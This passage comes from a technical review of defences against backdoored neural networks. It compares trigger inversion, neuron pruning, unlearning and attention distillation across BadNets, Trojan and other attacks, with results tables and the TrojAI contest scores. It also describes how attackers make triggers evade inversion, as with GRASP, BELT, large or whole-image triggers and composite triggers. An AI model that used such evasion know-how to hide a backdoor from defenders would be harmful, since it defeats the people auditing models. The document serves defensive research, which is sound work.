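Here $G(z)$ is the trigger that the generator makes from noise $z$, and $F$ is the probability the network gives the tested label when an image carries that trigger. The first part is a penalty that disappears once $F$ reaches $\tau$, so it doesn't reward stronger triggers beyond that level. In the second part, $\hat{I}$ estimates how varied the generator's output is, using a second noise sample $z'$, and $\alpha$ sets how much that variety counts. With $\alpha = 0$ the generator produced only a few patterns, and when $\alpha$ was too large it produced many that didn't work.

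Qiao and colleagues trained generators with $\tau$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The triggers from the stricter generators mostly fell within the range of those from the looser ones, and together they show how the backdoor's strength varies across patterns.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on 51 black-and-white triggers, which represent all 512 possible 3-by-3 patterns if rotations, mirror images and colour inversions count as the same. Because the generator's triggers had a fixed size, they compared success rates between labels, whereas Wang and colleagues compared trigger sizes. The generated triggers worked on more than 94.3% of images on average for the true target label, and on less than 5.8% for every other label. A nine-pixel patch is too small to push images towards a clean label by accident, so the target label stood out without an anomaly index.

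The method requires the trigger's approximate size, which a defender normally doesn't know. It has also only been shown to work on very small patches. A generator outputs 27 numbers for a 3-by-3 colour trigger, but would have to output more than 10,000 for the 59-by-59-pixel Trojan square that Wang and colleagues tested. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a different type of generator could handle large triggers and learn their shape, but leave this to future work.

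## Repairing a model with the recovered trigger

Trigger inversion gives the defender a likely target label and a pattern that makes the network assign that label to almost any image. Wang and colleagues used the pattern to filter inputs, prune neurons and make the network unlearn the backdoor. They tested whether each repair stopped the attacker's real trigger on the four BadNets networks and two Trojan networks they had scanned.

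### Filtering suspicious inputs

The filter leaves the network unchanged and checks each input. The defender stamps clean images with the recovered trigger and finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activation rises most. The filter averages the activations of those neurons on each new input and rejects the input if the average exceeds a threshold. The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold, because the choice depends on how often ordinary inputs exceed it. A system that has to answer every input could return a safe default label instead of rejecting the input.

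Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the attacker's trigger. At a threshold that rejected 5% of the clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of the triggered images on every BadNets network. On the two Trojan networks it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, and it missed far more at thresholds that rejected fewer clean images. This is probably because the recovered Trojan triggers mostly activate different neurons from the attacker's triggers.

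A false alarm rate of 5% is high for a check that runs on every input. If one input in a thousand carried a trigger, the filter would reject about 50 ordinary inputs for each triggered one. Wang and colleagues present the filter as a way to gain time while the defender repairs the network, and the Trojan results don't support using it for more than that.

### Pruning neurons

Pruning permanently sets the output of chosen neurons to zero. The defender ranks the neurons in one layer by how much more strongly they activate on images with the recovered trigger than on clean images, then prunes them from the top of the ranking until the recovered trigger stops working.

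On the traffic-sign network, deleting about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. The top 1% of neurons are enough to enable the backdoor, but deleting only those doesn't stop it, because lower-ranked neurons can also carry the signal to the target label.

How well pruning works depends on the layer. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face network has only 160 neurons, and many of them are used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning there reduced the attack success rate to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better. In all four BadNets networks, it brought the attack success rate below 1% by deleting at most 8% of the neurons, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

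Pruning failed on the network with the Trojan square. After Wang and colleagues deleted 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, the recovered trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. A real defender can measure only the first figure and would conclude that the repair had nearly succeeded. On the traffic-sign network the two success rates fell together, so a defender could rely on the recovered trigger to decide when to stop pruning.

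### Unlearning

Unlearning trains the network to classify inputs correctly even when they carry the recovered trigger. Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of the clean training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of it, kept the correct labels and trained the network for one epoch. For comparison, they repeated this with the attacker's trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's trigger before and after each kind of training.

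| Network | Before | Recovered trigger | Attacker's trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BadNets | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face, BadNets | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig, BadNets | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

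Unlearning with the recovered trigger worked on all six networks. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. The accuracy of the two Trojan networks rose from about 71% to about 79%, because the attack had damaged their ordinary performance and the clean images repaired it. When Wang and colleagues gave each pixel of the BadNets square a random colour, the method still reduced attack success rates to below 4.2%.

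These defenders had a lot of clean data. Ten per cent of the traffic-sign collection is about 3,500 images, but ten per cent of the 2.6 million images in the face collection behind the Trojan networks would be about 260,000. PubFig has only 5,850 training images, and Wang and colleagues used all of them. They report that the results depend little on the amount of data. Unlearning takes more computation than pruning, but ten to a hundred times less than training the network from scratch.

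### Why unlearning tolerates a wrong trigger

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each repair determines what to change. In pruning, the defender selects which neurons to remove, whereas in unlearning, training determines which weights change.

The network's score for the target label $t$ is a weighted sum $\sum_j w_{tj} a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer before and $w_{tj}$ is the weight connecting it to the label. With the usual cross-entropy loss $L$, the gradient for one of these weights is

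$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{tj}} = (p_t - y_t)\, a_j$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives the target label, and $y_t$ is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise. On a clean image of another class, $p_t$ is already near 0, so training barely changes the weight. When such an image carries the recovered trigger, $p_t$ is near 1 and the gradient is about $a_j$, so training lowers the weight from each active neuron in proportion to its activation.

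After one step with learning rate $\eta$, the target label's score on an image with the attacker's trigger falls by about

$$\eta \sum_j a_j^{\text{rec}}\, a_j^{\text{att}}$$

where the two activations are those that the recovered trigger and the attacker's trigger produce. The sum covers the whole layer, so the two triggers don't need to share their most excited neurons. A neuron that responds moderately to the recovered trigger and strongly to the attacker's still contributes a lot. In the Trojan square network, the recovered trigger excited the backdoor's main neurons about half as strongly as the attacker's, so unlearning would weaken their connections to the target label about half as fast as it would with the real trigger.

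Pruning can leave the same neuron in place if other neurons rank higher. The defender deletes those first, and the recovered trigger may stop working before the defender reaches this one. The attacker's trigger can then still use it at full strength.

This account covers a single step in a single layer, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. The recovered triggers differed most from the originals in the Trojan networks, but training on clean images alone nearly repaired those networks, probably because the attack had adjusted only a few neurons and layers. In the BadNets networks, the recovered trigger was clearly responsible for the repair, but it was also close to the original. The experiment included no network where the trigger was poorly recovered and the backdoor survived training on clean images.

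Among the BadNets networks, a closer match between the recovered and original triggers seemed to make the repair more effective. The traffic-sign network had the highest neuron overlap between the two triggers and the lowest remaining attack success rate. The digit network came next on both measures, then PubFig, then YouTube Face. However, there are only four networks, and they also differ in size and number of labels.

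Wu and colleagues measured how well a BadNets backdoor generalises to misplaced triggers. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained on a patch in the top-left corner also responded to the patch in the top-right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Generalisation improved as the attacker poisoned more of the data. A network that treats two triggers alike should unlearn them together, but these results suggest a defender can't rely on that when the recovered trigger is in the wrong place.

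### How exact the recovered trigger has to be

One result suggests that the defender hardly needs to recover the trigger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Isolate Trigger* that once the defender knows the target label, unlearning even with random images in place of the trigger can bring the attack success rate below 30%. They credit the finding to a 2022 paper on a method called BAERASER. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), BAERASER recovers triggers with the generator that Qiao and colleagues designed, then removes them by gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on chosen examples. An adjustable penalty limits the damage to clean accuracy.

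Random patterns would do little in Wang and colleagues' version of unlearning. The network doesn't usually give the target label to a random pattern, so the label's probability $p_t$ is near 0 and there is almost no error to correct. If gradient ascent instead pushes the network away from the target label directly, each step lowers the weights to that label by an amount proportional to $1 - p_t$, which is largest when the network isn't giving the label at all. That would explain why the defender has to know the label but not the trigger. It would also make the penalty necessary, since the same step makes the network worse at recognising genuine images of the target class.

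A repair that leaves the backdoor working on up to 30% of images isn't good, and Sun and colleagues argue that recovering the trigger precisely still matters. Their first reason is that attackers now hide triggers among an image's natural features, so an ordinary search may recover those features instead. On face networks, for example, *Neural Cleanse* tended to produce the target person's face and miss the real trigger.

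Their own method tries to separate the two. It looks for a change that moves an image away from its own label, without naming a target, so it doesn't have to build the features of any target class. It also trains a small network on the defender's clean data and compares how sensitive the outputs of this network and the suspect one are to small changes in the input. The search keeps only the parts of the image where the suspect network is moderately more sensitive than the clean one. Natural features should lie above that range and meaningless noise below it.

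Their second reason is a correlation across six of their test settings. The average pixel difference between the recovered and original triggers ranged from 0.0026 to 0.2897, and the attack success rate after unlearning ranged from 0.04% to 2.60%. The six settings rank in the same order on both measures. But the two settings with the highest success rates, 2.17% and 2.60%, both used faint stripes across the whole image, while the rate in the other four was at most 0.22%. Such a trigger may be harder both to recover and to unlearn, in which case better recovery wouldn't necessarily improve the repair. Sun and colleagues didn't test this by unlearning the same network with a more and a less accurately recovered trigger.

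Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test when they compared the recovered trigger with the attacker's own. Perfect recovery would have lowered the attack success rate by 6.7 points on YouTube Face, 4.7 on PubFig and 3.7 on the Trojan square, and by almost nothing on the other three networks. Precise recovery evidently helps, but for fixed patches it only slightly improves an already good repair.

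If the recovered trigger stops working after unlearning, that is only weak evidence that the attacker's trigger has stopped working too. Sun and colleagues also ran their search on clean networks and found patterns that sent between 74% and 90% of images to one label. Unlearning reduced these rates to below 0.3%. Training a network to ignore a known pattern is easy, but the defender has no direct way to test the attacker's trigger, which is unknown.

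### Damage to the target class

Unlearning could also harm the network's recognition of the target class. It lowers the weights from every neuron that is active when the trigger is present, and some of those neurons also help recognise genuine images of that class. The clean images in the training sample counteract this, but only a few of them show the target class if there are many classes.

Overall clean accuracy can hide the damage that repair does to individual classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, point out that if one of $C$ equally common classes loses $\delta$ points of accuracy and the others don't change, overall accuracy falls by only $\delta / C$. A Trojan face network with 2,622 labels could lose all ability to recognise the target person after unlearning, and its overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.04 points. Gains in some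 classes can also cancel losses in others.

Song and colleagues give a CIFAR-100 example using the repair from *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, which pushes the weights away from their starting values and doesn't use a recovered trigger. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. They also cite earlier work that found backdoor unlearning hurts the target class more than the others and added a separate step to restore it. In their own experiments, the losses weren't limited to the target class, and the affected classes varied with the repair and the attack. A defender can detect this kind of damage by measuring accuracy for each class, which requires only clean images.

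### Comparison with attention distillation

Li and colleagues compared NAD with retraining on triggers recovered by the generator method of Qiao and colleagues. They gave both methods 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data and also retrained with the attacker's own trigger.

| Repair | Attack success, BadNets | Clean accuracy, BadNets | Attack success, clean-label | Clean accuracy, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
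| None | 100% | 85.65% | 99.21% | 82.43% |
| Retraining, recovered triggers | 4.96% | 81.23% | 31.23% | 79.12% |
| Retraining, attacker's trigger | 3.91% | 82.14% | 25.23% | 79.57% |
| NAD | 4.77% | 81.17% | 9.18% | 80.34% |

NAD and retraining with the recovered trigger worked equally well on BadNets, but NAD did much better on the clean-label attack. Imperfect recovery explains only 6 of the 22 percentage points between them, since retraining with the attacker's own trigger still left an attack success rate of 25.23%. Li and colleagues suggest that retraining can repair a backdoor that depends on a few neurons, but not one built from complex noise and a stronger pattern.

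This comparison did not include Trojan. In separate experiments, unlearning reduced the attack success rate to 3.70% and 0% on the two Trojan networks that Wang and colleagues tested, while NAD reduced it to 19.63% on the one that Li and colleagues trained. These figures don't show that unlearning is better against Trojan, because the experiments differed in both the attack and the data. Wang and colleagues tested the original attack, which training on clean images alone nearly removed, while Li and colleagues used the benchmark version, which mostly survived clean fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' networks were for face recognition, and the defender had far more clean data for them.

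Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench includes both repairs and the Trojan attack, listed as TrojanNN, in a common framework. The evaluation covers four image collections, four architectures and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and gives both Neural Cleanse and NAD 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, the two repairs behaved much like fine-tuning. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack success rate left after repair first increased and then dropped sharply. The similarity makes sense because both methods are forms of fine-tuning, with stamped images added in Neural Cleanse and an attention penalty added in NAD.

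Most repairs in the benchmark removed BadNets easily, but Blended resisted most of them. Repairs were much less effective on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three collections of smaller images. In NAD, a larger weight on the attention term weakened the backdoor more but lowered clean accuracy, and a weight small enough to preserve clean accuracy left the Blended backdoor working.

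Wu and colleagues also measured how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, and their results may help to explain why Trojan is harder to remove than BadNets. With Trojan, the loss on triggered images was even flatter than the loss on clean images, while with BadNets the loss on triggered images was very sharp. Where the loss is flat, a small change to the weights barely weakens the backdoor, so a repair has to move the weights further. Wu and colleagues offer the flatness as a partial explanation of how well such triggers generalise, but they didn't test whether it predicts the success of a repair.

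More recent results show a difference that does not appear in the BadNets comparison. The table gives the attack success rate after each repair, as reported in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* for CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network and a 10% poisoning rate. WaNet bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern.

| Attack | Before | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
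| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.48% | 1.27% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.92% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.1% | 7.53% |
| SIG | 98.27% | 2.37% | 98.27% |

NAD left an attack success rate of 2.14% on BadNets, so the three repairs are practically equal there. On Blended and SIG, *Neural Cleanse* left both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy unchanged to the hundredth of a point, presumably because it flagged no label as suspicious and so did no training. It repairs a model only after detecting a backdoor, and a trigger that covers the whole image isn't small enough to stand out. Fine-tuning and NAD don't depend on detection, and on SIG even plain fine-tuning succeeded.

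*MM-BD* (2022), a paper on detecting many kinds of backdoor, tested the *Neural Cleanse* repair separately from its detection step. Researchers gave the repair the true target label, whether or not *Neural Cleanse* had detected it, and ran it on ten groups of attacks on CIFAR-10. The repair significantly reduced the attack success rate for most of the groups. These results show how well the repair can work when the target label is known, but in practice a defender has to find the label first.

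Under favourable conditions, repair with a recovered trigger can beat NAD on a wide range of attacks. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) compares the two on CIFAR-10 in twelve attack settings, with hyperparameters tuned to give each method its best result. *Neural Cleanse* left an attack success rate between 0.6% and 3.4% in eleven settings and 13.8% in the other. NAD left between 1.9% and 8.7% in ten settings, and 10.6% and 71.3% in the other two. A defender who can't measure the attack success rate can't tune either method this way, and the 71.3% result shows that NAD can fail even when tuned.

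Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, object to trigger reconstruction more generally, because it requires the defender to know what kind of trigger the attacker might have used. The mask and pattern of *Neural Cleanse*, for example, describe a patch well but a warped image badly. Their method replaces the network's last layer with random weights arranged so that every class is equally far from every other, freezes that layer and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Like NAD, it needs neither a trigger nor a target label. They replace the last layer because they found that backdoors distort it, making the weights for the target class consistently smaller than those for other classes. The method did about as well as other repairs against standard poisoning attacks on ordinary image classifiers, and better against more sophisticated attacks and on large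 transformers.

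## Why a single fixed trigger suits both methods

The usual test backdoor is a small bright square with four properties that researchers rarely vary one at a time. The pattern is the same on every input, it is compact (a few pixels that lie together), it has one target label, and it is strong, meaning that it pushes the network's output further towards that label than it needs to. The BadNets square and the Trojan patch have all four, so a defence that works against them could depend on any of these properties.

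### What inversion needs from the trigger

Inversion needs the trigger to be the same for every input, because the search fits one mask and one pattern to a whole set of clean images. Wang and colleagues rely on this for their size bound, $\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t|$, which means the smallest pattern that sends every image to the target label is no larger than the attacker's trigger. If the trigger changed from image to image, the bound would fail, because there might be no small pattern that works on all of them.

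The bound is useful because the trigger is compact. It would also hold for a trigger that repaints the whole image, but it would then be as large as the image, and the target label might not stand out.

The comparison between labels works because the trigger has a single target label. *Neural Cleanse* compares each label's mask with the median of all the masks, and the median represents clean labels only if most labels are clean. Wang and colleagues assume they are, because an attacker who plants many backdoors in one network risks discovery.

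Strength doesn't appear in the bound, but it affects how far below the bound the search can get. Suppose that in a linear model the correct label's score exceeds the target label's by a margin of 8 for every image, and that overwriting a pixel reduces the margin by a fixed amount, regardless of the other pixels. If overwriting an ordinary pixel reduces the margin by 0.1, the search needs 80 pixels to reach a clean label.

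Now suppose the attacker has planted a 4-by-4 trigger whose 16 pixels contribute 0.8 each. The whole trigger contributes 12.8, which is 4.8 more than necessary. The search pays a penalty for every pixel it uses, so it stops at

$$k = \frac{8}{0.8} = 10$$

pixels and leaves out the other six. If the attacker doubles the strength to 1.6 per pixel, five pixels are enough. Strong triggers therefore come back smaller than the attacker made them, and the target label stands out more, since its mask is now 16 times smaller than a clean label's instead of eight times.

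The recovered BadNets masks fit this model loosely. They ranged from 30% of the attacker's mask on one face network to 92% on traffic signs. Under the model, the face trigger therefore had about three times the strength it needed, and the traffic-sign trigger had barely more than it needed. The model doesn't fit the Trojan networks, where the search found another pattern in a different part of the image that worked with fewer pixels, rather than trimming the attacker's patch.

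The model also shows why a large trigger can escape detection. If the total contribution stays at 12.8 but is spread over $n$ pixels, each pixel contributes $12.8/n$, and the search must use $0.625n$ of them. That is 10 pixels for a 16-pixel trigger, 40 for a 64-pixel trigger and 80 for a 128-pixel trigger. A clean label also takes 80 pixels, so the backdoor with the 128-pixel trigger no longer stands out.

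### Strong triggers that are hard to recover

In the linear model, half of the trigger produces half of the effect, so a search that has found part of the trigger improves its result by finding more. Real networks often behave similarly. Reese and colleagues' final report on the TrojAI programme describes research into why gradient-based inversion works. The research found that a backdoored network's output tends to change slowly around inputs that carry the trigger. A roughly correct pattern therefore works to some degree, and the gradient can improve it.

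An attacker can remove this tolerance and keep the trigger. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) describes two attacks that do so. GRASP shrinks the region around the planted trigger in which similar patterns still work, and BELT suppresses the network's response to fuzzy copies of the trigger. In both cases the planted trigger works about as well as before, but a search has much less to guide it. The paper concludes that a trigger's effectiveness and the difficulty of recovering a working one "need not move together".

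The same problem appeared in the contest's object-detection rounds, where the networks locate and name several objects in a picture. Most triggers there are patches, because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object. Reese and colleagues report that when an attacker trains the network to respond only to the exact patch, the search often recovers patterns that work only 50% to 70% of the time. Searches on clean networks can also turn up patches that work more than half of the time, so the success rate alone barely separates backdoored networks from clean ones. The ODSCAN detector therefore also checks how confident the network is in each detection.

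A strong trigger therefore helps inversion only if approximations of it also activate the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning usually produces this tolerance as a side effect, which may be why strength and tolerance are easy to confuse.

### What attention distillation gets from the trigger

NAD doesn't search for a trigger, so it doesn't strictly need any of the four properties. Its attention term compares attention maps without using labels, so the number of target labels doesn't enter the loss. The defender doesn't have to describe the trigger's shape. A fixed trigger might still help indirectly, because a backdoor that always responds to one pattern may be confined to fewer channels, but no experiment on NAD has isolated this effect.

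Compactness matters for how visible the trigger is in an attention map. In the network that Li and colleagues used, the last layer group has 64 channels, each with an 8-by-8 grid. Suppose every activation is 0.5 on an ordinary image, and a trigger in the corner raises 16 of the 64 channels to 1.5 at the corner position. A value of 1.5 in one channel isn't remarkable, because ordinary objects also excite single channels. The map adds up the squares of all the channels. At an ordinary position the sum is

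$$64 \times 0.5^2 = 16$$

and at the corner it is

$$48 \times 0.5^2 + 16 \times 1.5^2 = 48$$

The corner is three times as bright as its surroundings. If the map added absolute values instead of squares, the corner would have 48 against 32, only one and a half times as bright. Li and colleagues' plots of a triggered image show the same pattern, with the trigger's effect appearing as small spots scattered over different channels and the map gathering them in one place.

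A trigger that covers the whole image can be much harder to detect in an attention map. If it raised the same 16 channels at all 64 positions, every position would have the value 48. NAD divides each map by its length, which would make this map identical to the clean one.

This argument concerns triggered images, but NAD trains only on clean ones. It explains why a researcher who already has the trigger can see it in the attention maps, but not why NAD should remove the backdoor. Li and colleagues' main results don't suggest that a compact trigger helps NAD. After NAD, the three triggers that covered the whole image worked on between 2.52% and 4.04% of images, while the three with a 3-by-3 pattern worked on between 4.77% and 19.63%. The attacks also differed in other ways, including the poisoning rate and $\beta$, so this doesn't show that a compact trigger protects a backdoor either.

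### Testing whether strength helps

Li and colleagues tested the effect of a trigger's strength more directly, although they were mainly interested in its position. They reasoned that a trigger in the centre of the image could weaken NAD. Most CIFAR-10 objects are there, so the network already attends to the centre and the trigger would shift its attention less. They planted BadNets backdoors with a black-and-white square in the centre and multiplied the square's pixel values by a factor $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 1. The table gives attack success rates.

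| $\alpha$ | Before repair | After clean fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.85% | 7.51% | 4.92% |
| 0.5 | 99.87% | 7.65% | 3.98% |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 12.65% | 4.08% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 90.77% | 5.83% |

Fine-tuning erased the faint versions but left the full-strength one almost intact. NAD removed all four about equally well, with clean accuracy between 78.91% and 80.41%. If stronger backdoors were easier to remove, the success rates in the table would fall as trigger strength increased, but they don't for either method. The strongest trigger was the hardest to remove for both, though for NAD the difference is too small to mean much.

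The result for $\alpha = 1$ favours NAD over fine-tuning. NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network, so it probably still had most of its backdoor, yet the student lost nearly all of it. NAD also removed nearly all of the Trojan backdoor, which had survived fine-tuning too. However, Li and colleagues doubled $\beta$ to 20,000 for the full-strength square, and a defender who didn't know the trigger's strength would have had no reason to do that.

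Li and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning failed because clean images are less able to overwrite the centre of the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because the faint squares were in the centre too and fine-tuning removed them. The faint squares were almost black, because they were made by multiplying a black-and-white square by 0.2. During fine-tuning, Li and colleagues also blanked out a random 9-by-9 square in every image and kept the correct label, which may have taught the network to ignore dark squares. A bright checkerboard looks much less like a blank square, so it would have survived. A run without the blanked-out squares would test this hypothesis.

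The backdoor worked on more than 99.8% of images at every value of $\alpha$, so the test varied how bright the trigger was, not how reliably it worked. The test covered only one kind of attack and one network, but it is the closest thing to a controlled test of trigger strength for NAD. It supports the claim that NAD copes with a strong trigger that defeats plain fine-tuning, but not the broader claim that a strong trigger suits the method.

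### Larger, noisier and less regular triggers

Wang and colleagues ran the corresponding test for inversion by enlarging the white square on traffic signs. The recovered mask grew with the square, as the linear model predicts, and detection failed once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels.

An attacker has a reason to choose a larger patch, because it can do less damage to clean accuracy. Liu, Ma and colleagues found that on their face network a Trojan trigger covering 4% of the image lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 points, one covering 7% lowered it by 6.1 points, and one covering 10% did not lower it. But 10% is well below the sizes at which *Neural Cleanse* could no longer identify the target label, so the Trojan attacker gains little by making the patch larger than that.

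Noise in the pattern mattered less than size. Wang and colleagues found that the search did not recover the exact Trojan triggers and suspected that complicated patterns were the cause, so they tested the BadNets square with randomly coloured pixels. Detection still worked, and unlearning lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.1 points. The input filter did better than with the white square, missing less than 0.01% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Triangles and checkerboards on the traffic-sign network caused no problems either. The random colours were the same on every image, so the trigger was still fixed, and the search optimises the colours anyway. The poor recovery of the Trojan triggers therefore probably has more to do with how that attack targets particular neurons than with how noisy its patch looks.

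A realistic object is a harder test than a square. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* tested *Neural Cleanse* on several realistic-object triggers. In the table, "label given" means the researchers gave the method the attacker's chosen label, so it only had to recover the trigger and unlearn it.

| Trigger | Network | Attack success before | After *Neural Cleanse* | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
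| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 99.82% | 12.39% | No |
| Lipstick | Faces | 91.51% | 28.44% | Yes |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99.98% | 38.09% | Yes |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.82% | Yes |

The patterns recovered for the sunglasses had the wrong size, shape and colour. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the same face dataset, unlearning reduced the attack success rate of a 5-by-5 white square to 6.70%. The rate for the sunglasses after unlearning was nearly six times as high, even with the target label supplied. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* attributes the failure to the assumption that the trigger is small and contiguous.

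Size can't be the only cause, because lipstick covers little of a face and also survived. Lipstick and the Post-it note both appear in different places in different images, which breaks the assumption of a fixed position, yet the method did far better on the note. The sunglasses and the lipstick, however, both sit on features the network uses to recognise people. It may be easier for the search to build up a few features of the target person's face than to reproduce the accessory.

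The triangle and square seem to have failed for a different reason. The backdoor activates only when both shapes are present, so either shape alone has almost no effect. The linear model assumes that each pixel contributes separately, which isn't true of this kind of trigger. Finding half of the triangle doesn't improve the search's objective, and the gradient doesn't lead to the rest.

Qiao and colleagues' generator method reduced the sunglasses backdoor to 1.88%, but it was given the target label and the trigger's size and position, which a defender wouldn't have. Clean accuracy also fell from 97.89% to 77.64%.

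### What the TrojAI contest found

The TrojAI programme gives the broadest evidence on how well inversion works across many networks. Reese and colleagues warn that inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger. They mean small "in the feature space", the network's internal activations, which is a looser condition than a small patch of pixels. They add that inversion struggles when several triggers lead to one label or when a trigger looks like ordinary data, and that it often takes a lot of computation and careful tuning.

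They list results for 17 rounds, shown below, on the contest's scale of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

| Round | What the networks did | Highest score | Other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 | |
| August 2020 | Classified images | 0.91 | 0.88, 0.71 |
| December 2020 | Classified images | 0.92 | 0.91, 0.65 |
| February 2021 | Classified images | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.61 |
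| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of text | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| April 2021 | Judged the sentiment of text | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| May 2021 | Found names in text | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| January 2022 | Several language tasks | 0.92 | 0.85, 0.75 |
| August 2022 | Detected objects | 0.96 | |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 0.86 | |
| February 2023 | Detected objects | 0.93 | |
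| July 2023 | Steered an agent through a maze | 1.00 | |
| August 2023 | Steered an agent through a maze | 1.00 | |
| November 2023 | Recognised malicious Android apps | 0.99 | |
| February 2024 | Recognised malicious network traffic | 0.71 | |
| April 2024 | Generated text | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest scores are steady, but scores vary widely between teams. In the image rounds, one team scored 0.91 or more while another, also using inversion, scored as low as 0.61. Reese and colleagues also report each entry's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. A detector that answered 50% every time would score about 0.69. One entry in August 2020 scored 6.19, which means it often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A defender can't assume that a given implementation of inversion will do as well as the best one.

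None of the three rounds with perfect scores is good evidence that searching for a trigger works. The detector in both maze rounds measured how sensitive the agent's decisions were to its inputs, and its designers say it does not explicitly invert a trigger. The April 2024 round had two winners. One, BAIT, looks for the attacker's output text instead of the trigger, which its designers call target inversion. The other measured how strongly the network had memorised unusual sequences.

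That leaves the image and object-detection rounds as the best test of the original idea, and inversion did well there, with top scores between 0.86 and 0.96. Even these scores don't isolate results for fixed patches, because the contest's image triggers included photo filters as well as polygons and the table doesn't separate them. The lowest top score in that group came in the September 2022 round. Backdoored networks in that round's training set carried one or more patches each, so extra triggers may have made detection harder.

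Scanning also takes longer when there are more possible targets. In an object detector, any object could be the victim and any class the target. Existing scanners such as *Neural Cleanse* took 50 hours on average to scan one such network, while the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds because it discards most combinations of victim and target early.

### Why the Trojan results disagree

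Fine-tuning on clean images alone gave opposite results on Trojan in two of the main studies. It almost removed the backdoor from the original face networks in Wang and colleagues' study, but left most of it in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 version. The results were reversed for BadNets, which survived in Wang and colleagues' networks and mostly disappeared from Li and colleagues'. The table compares how the attackers planted each backdoor and how the researchers fine-tuned each network.

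| Backdoor | How it was planted | Share of images with the trigger | Clean images for fine-tuning | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, two face networks | Later layers retrained on generated faces | 50% | About 260,000, one pass | 10.91% and 0% |
| BadNets, four networks | Trained on real images | 10% to 20% | About 3,500 to 37,600, one pass | 93.30% to 95.69% |
| Trojan, CIFAR-10 | Whole network trained on real images | 5% | 2,500, until convergence | 71.76% |
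| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | Whole network trained on real images | 10% | 2,500, until convergence | 17.18% |

The BadNets reversal is easier to explain. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass over their clean images. Li and colleagues trained until convergence, started at a high learning rate of 0.1, and shifted, mirrored and partly blanked the images. In Xu and colleagues' audit, a higher learning rate alone was enough to remove BadNets. The difference in how hard the two groups fine-tuned could therefore explain the whole gap.

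Li and colleagues suggest that the black edges of their shifted images resembled the BadNets trigger. Their own description of the trigger weakens this idea, because its pixels are mid-grey and white (values 128 and 255). The edges also can't explain why Trojan survived better than BadNets, because it did so under other image alterations too. With only small blanked-out squares, BadNets fell to 28.17% and Trojan to 50.22%. With Mixup, which blends pairs of images, BadNets fell to 68.22% and Trojan only to 96.20%.

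The poisoning rate may explain part of that order. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data for BadNets and 5% for Trojan. Min and colleagues could remove backdoors by fine-tuning when the rate was 10%, but mostly couldn't at 5%. When Xia and colleagues poisoned 20% for both attacks, fine-tuning reduced both attacks' success rates to below 5%. In *PBP* (2024), a paper on repairing malware classifiers, two fine-tuning methods similarly removed one backdoor at poisoning rates of 2% to 5%, but not at 0.5%. The rate needed for fine-tuning to work evidently depends on the task.

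Wu and colleagues found that a heavily poisoned network has more left to learn from clean images, which would explain why the poisoning rate matters. But Zhu and colleagues found that Trojan outlasted BadNets by a wide margin in their tests too, so the trigger itself probably contributes.

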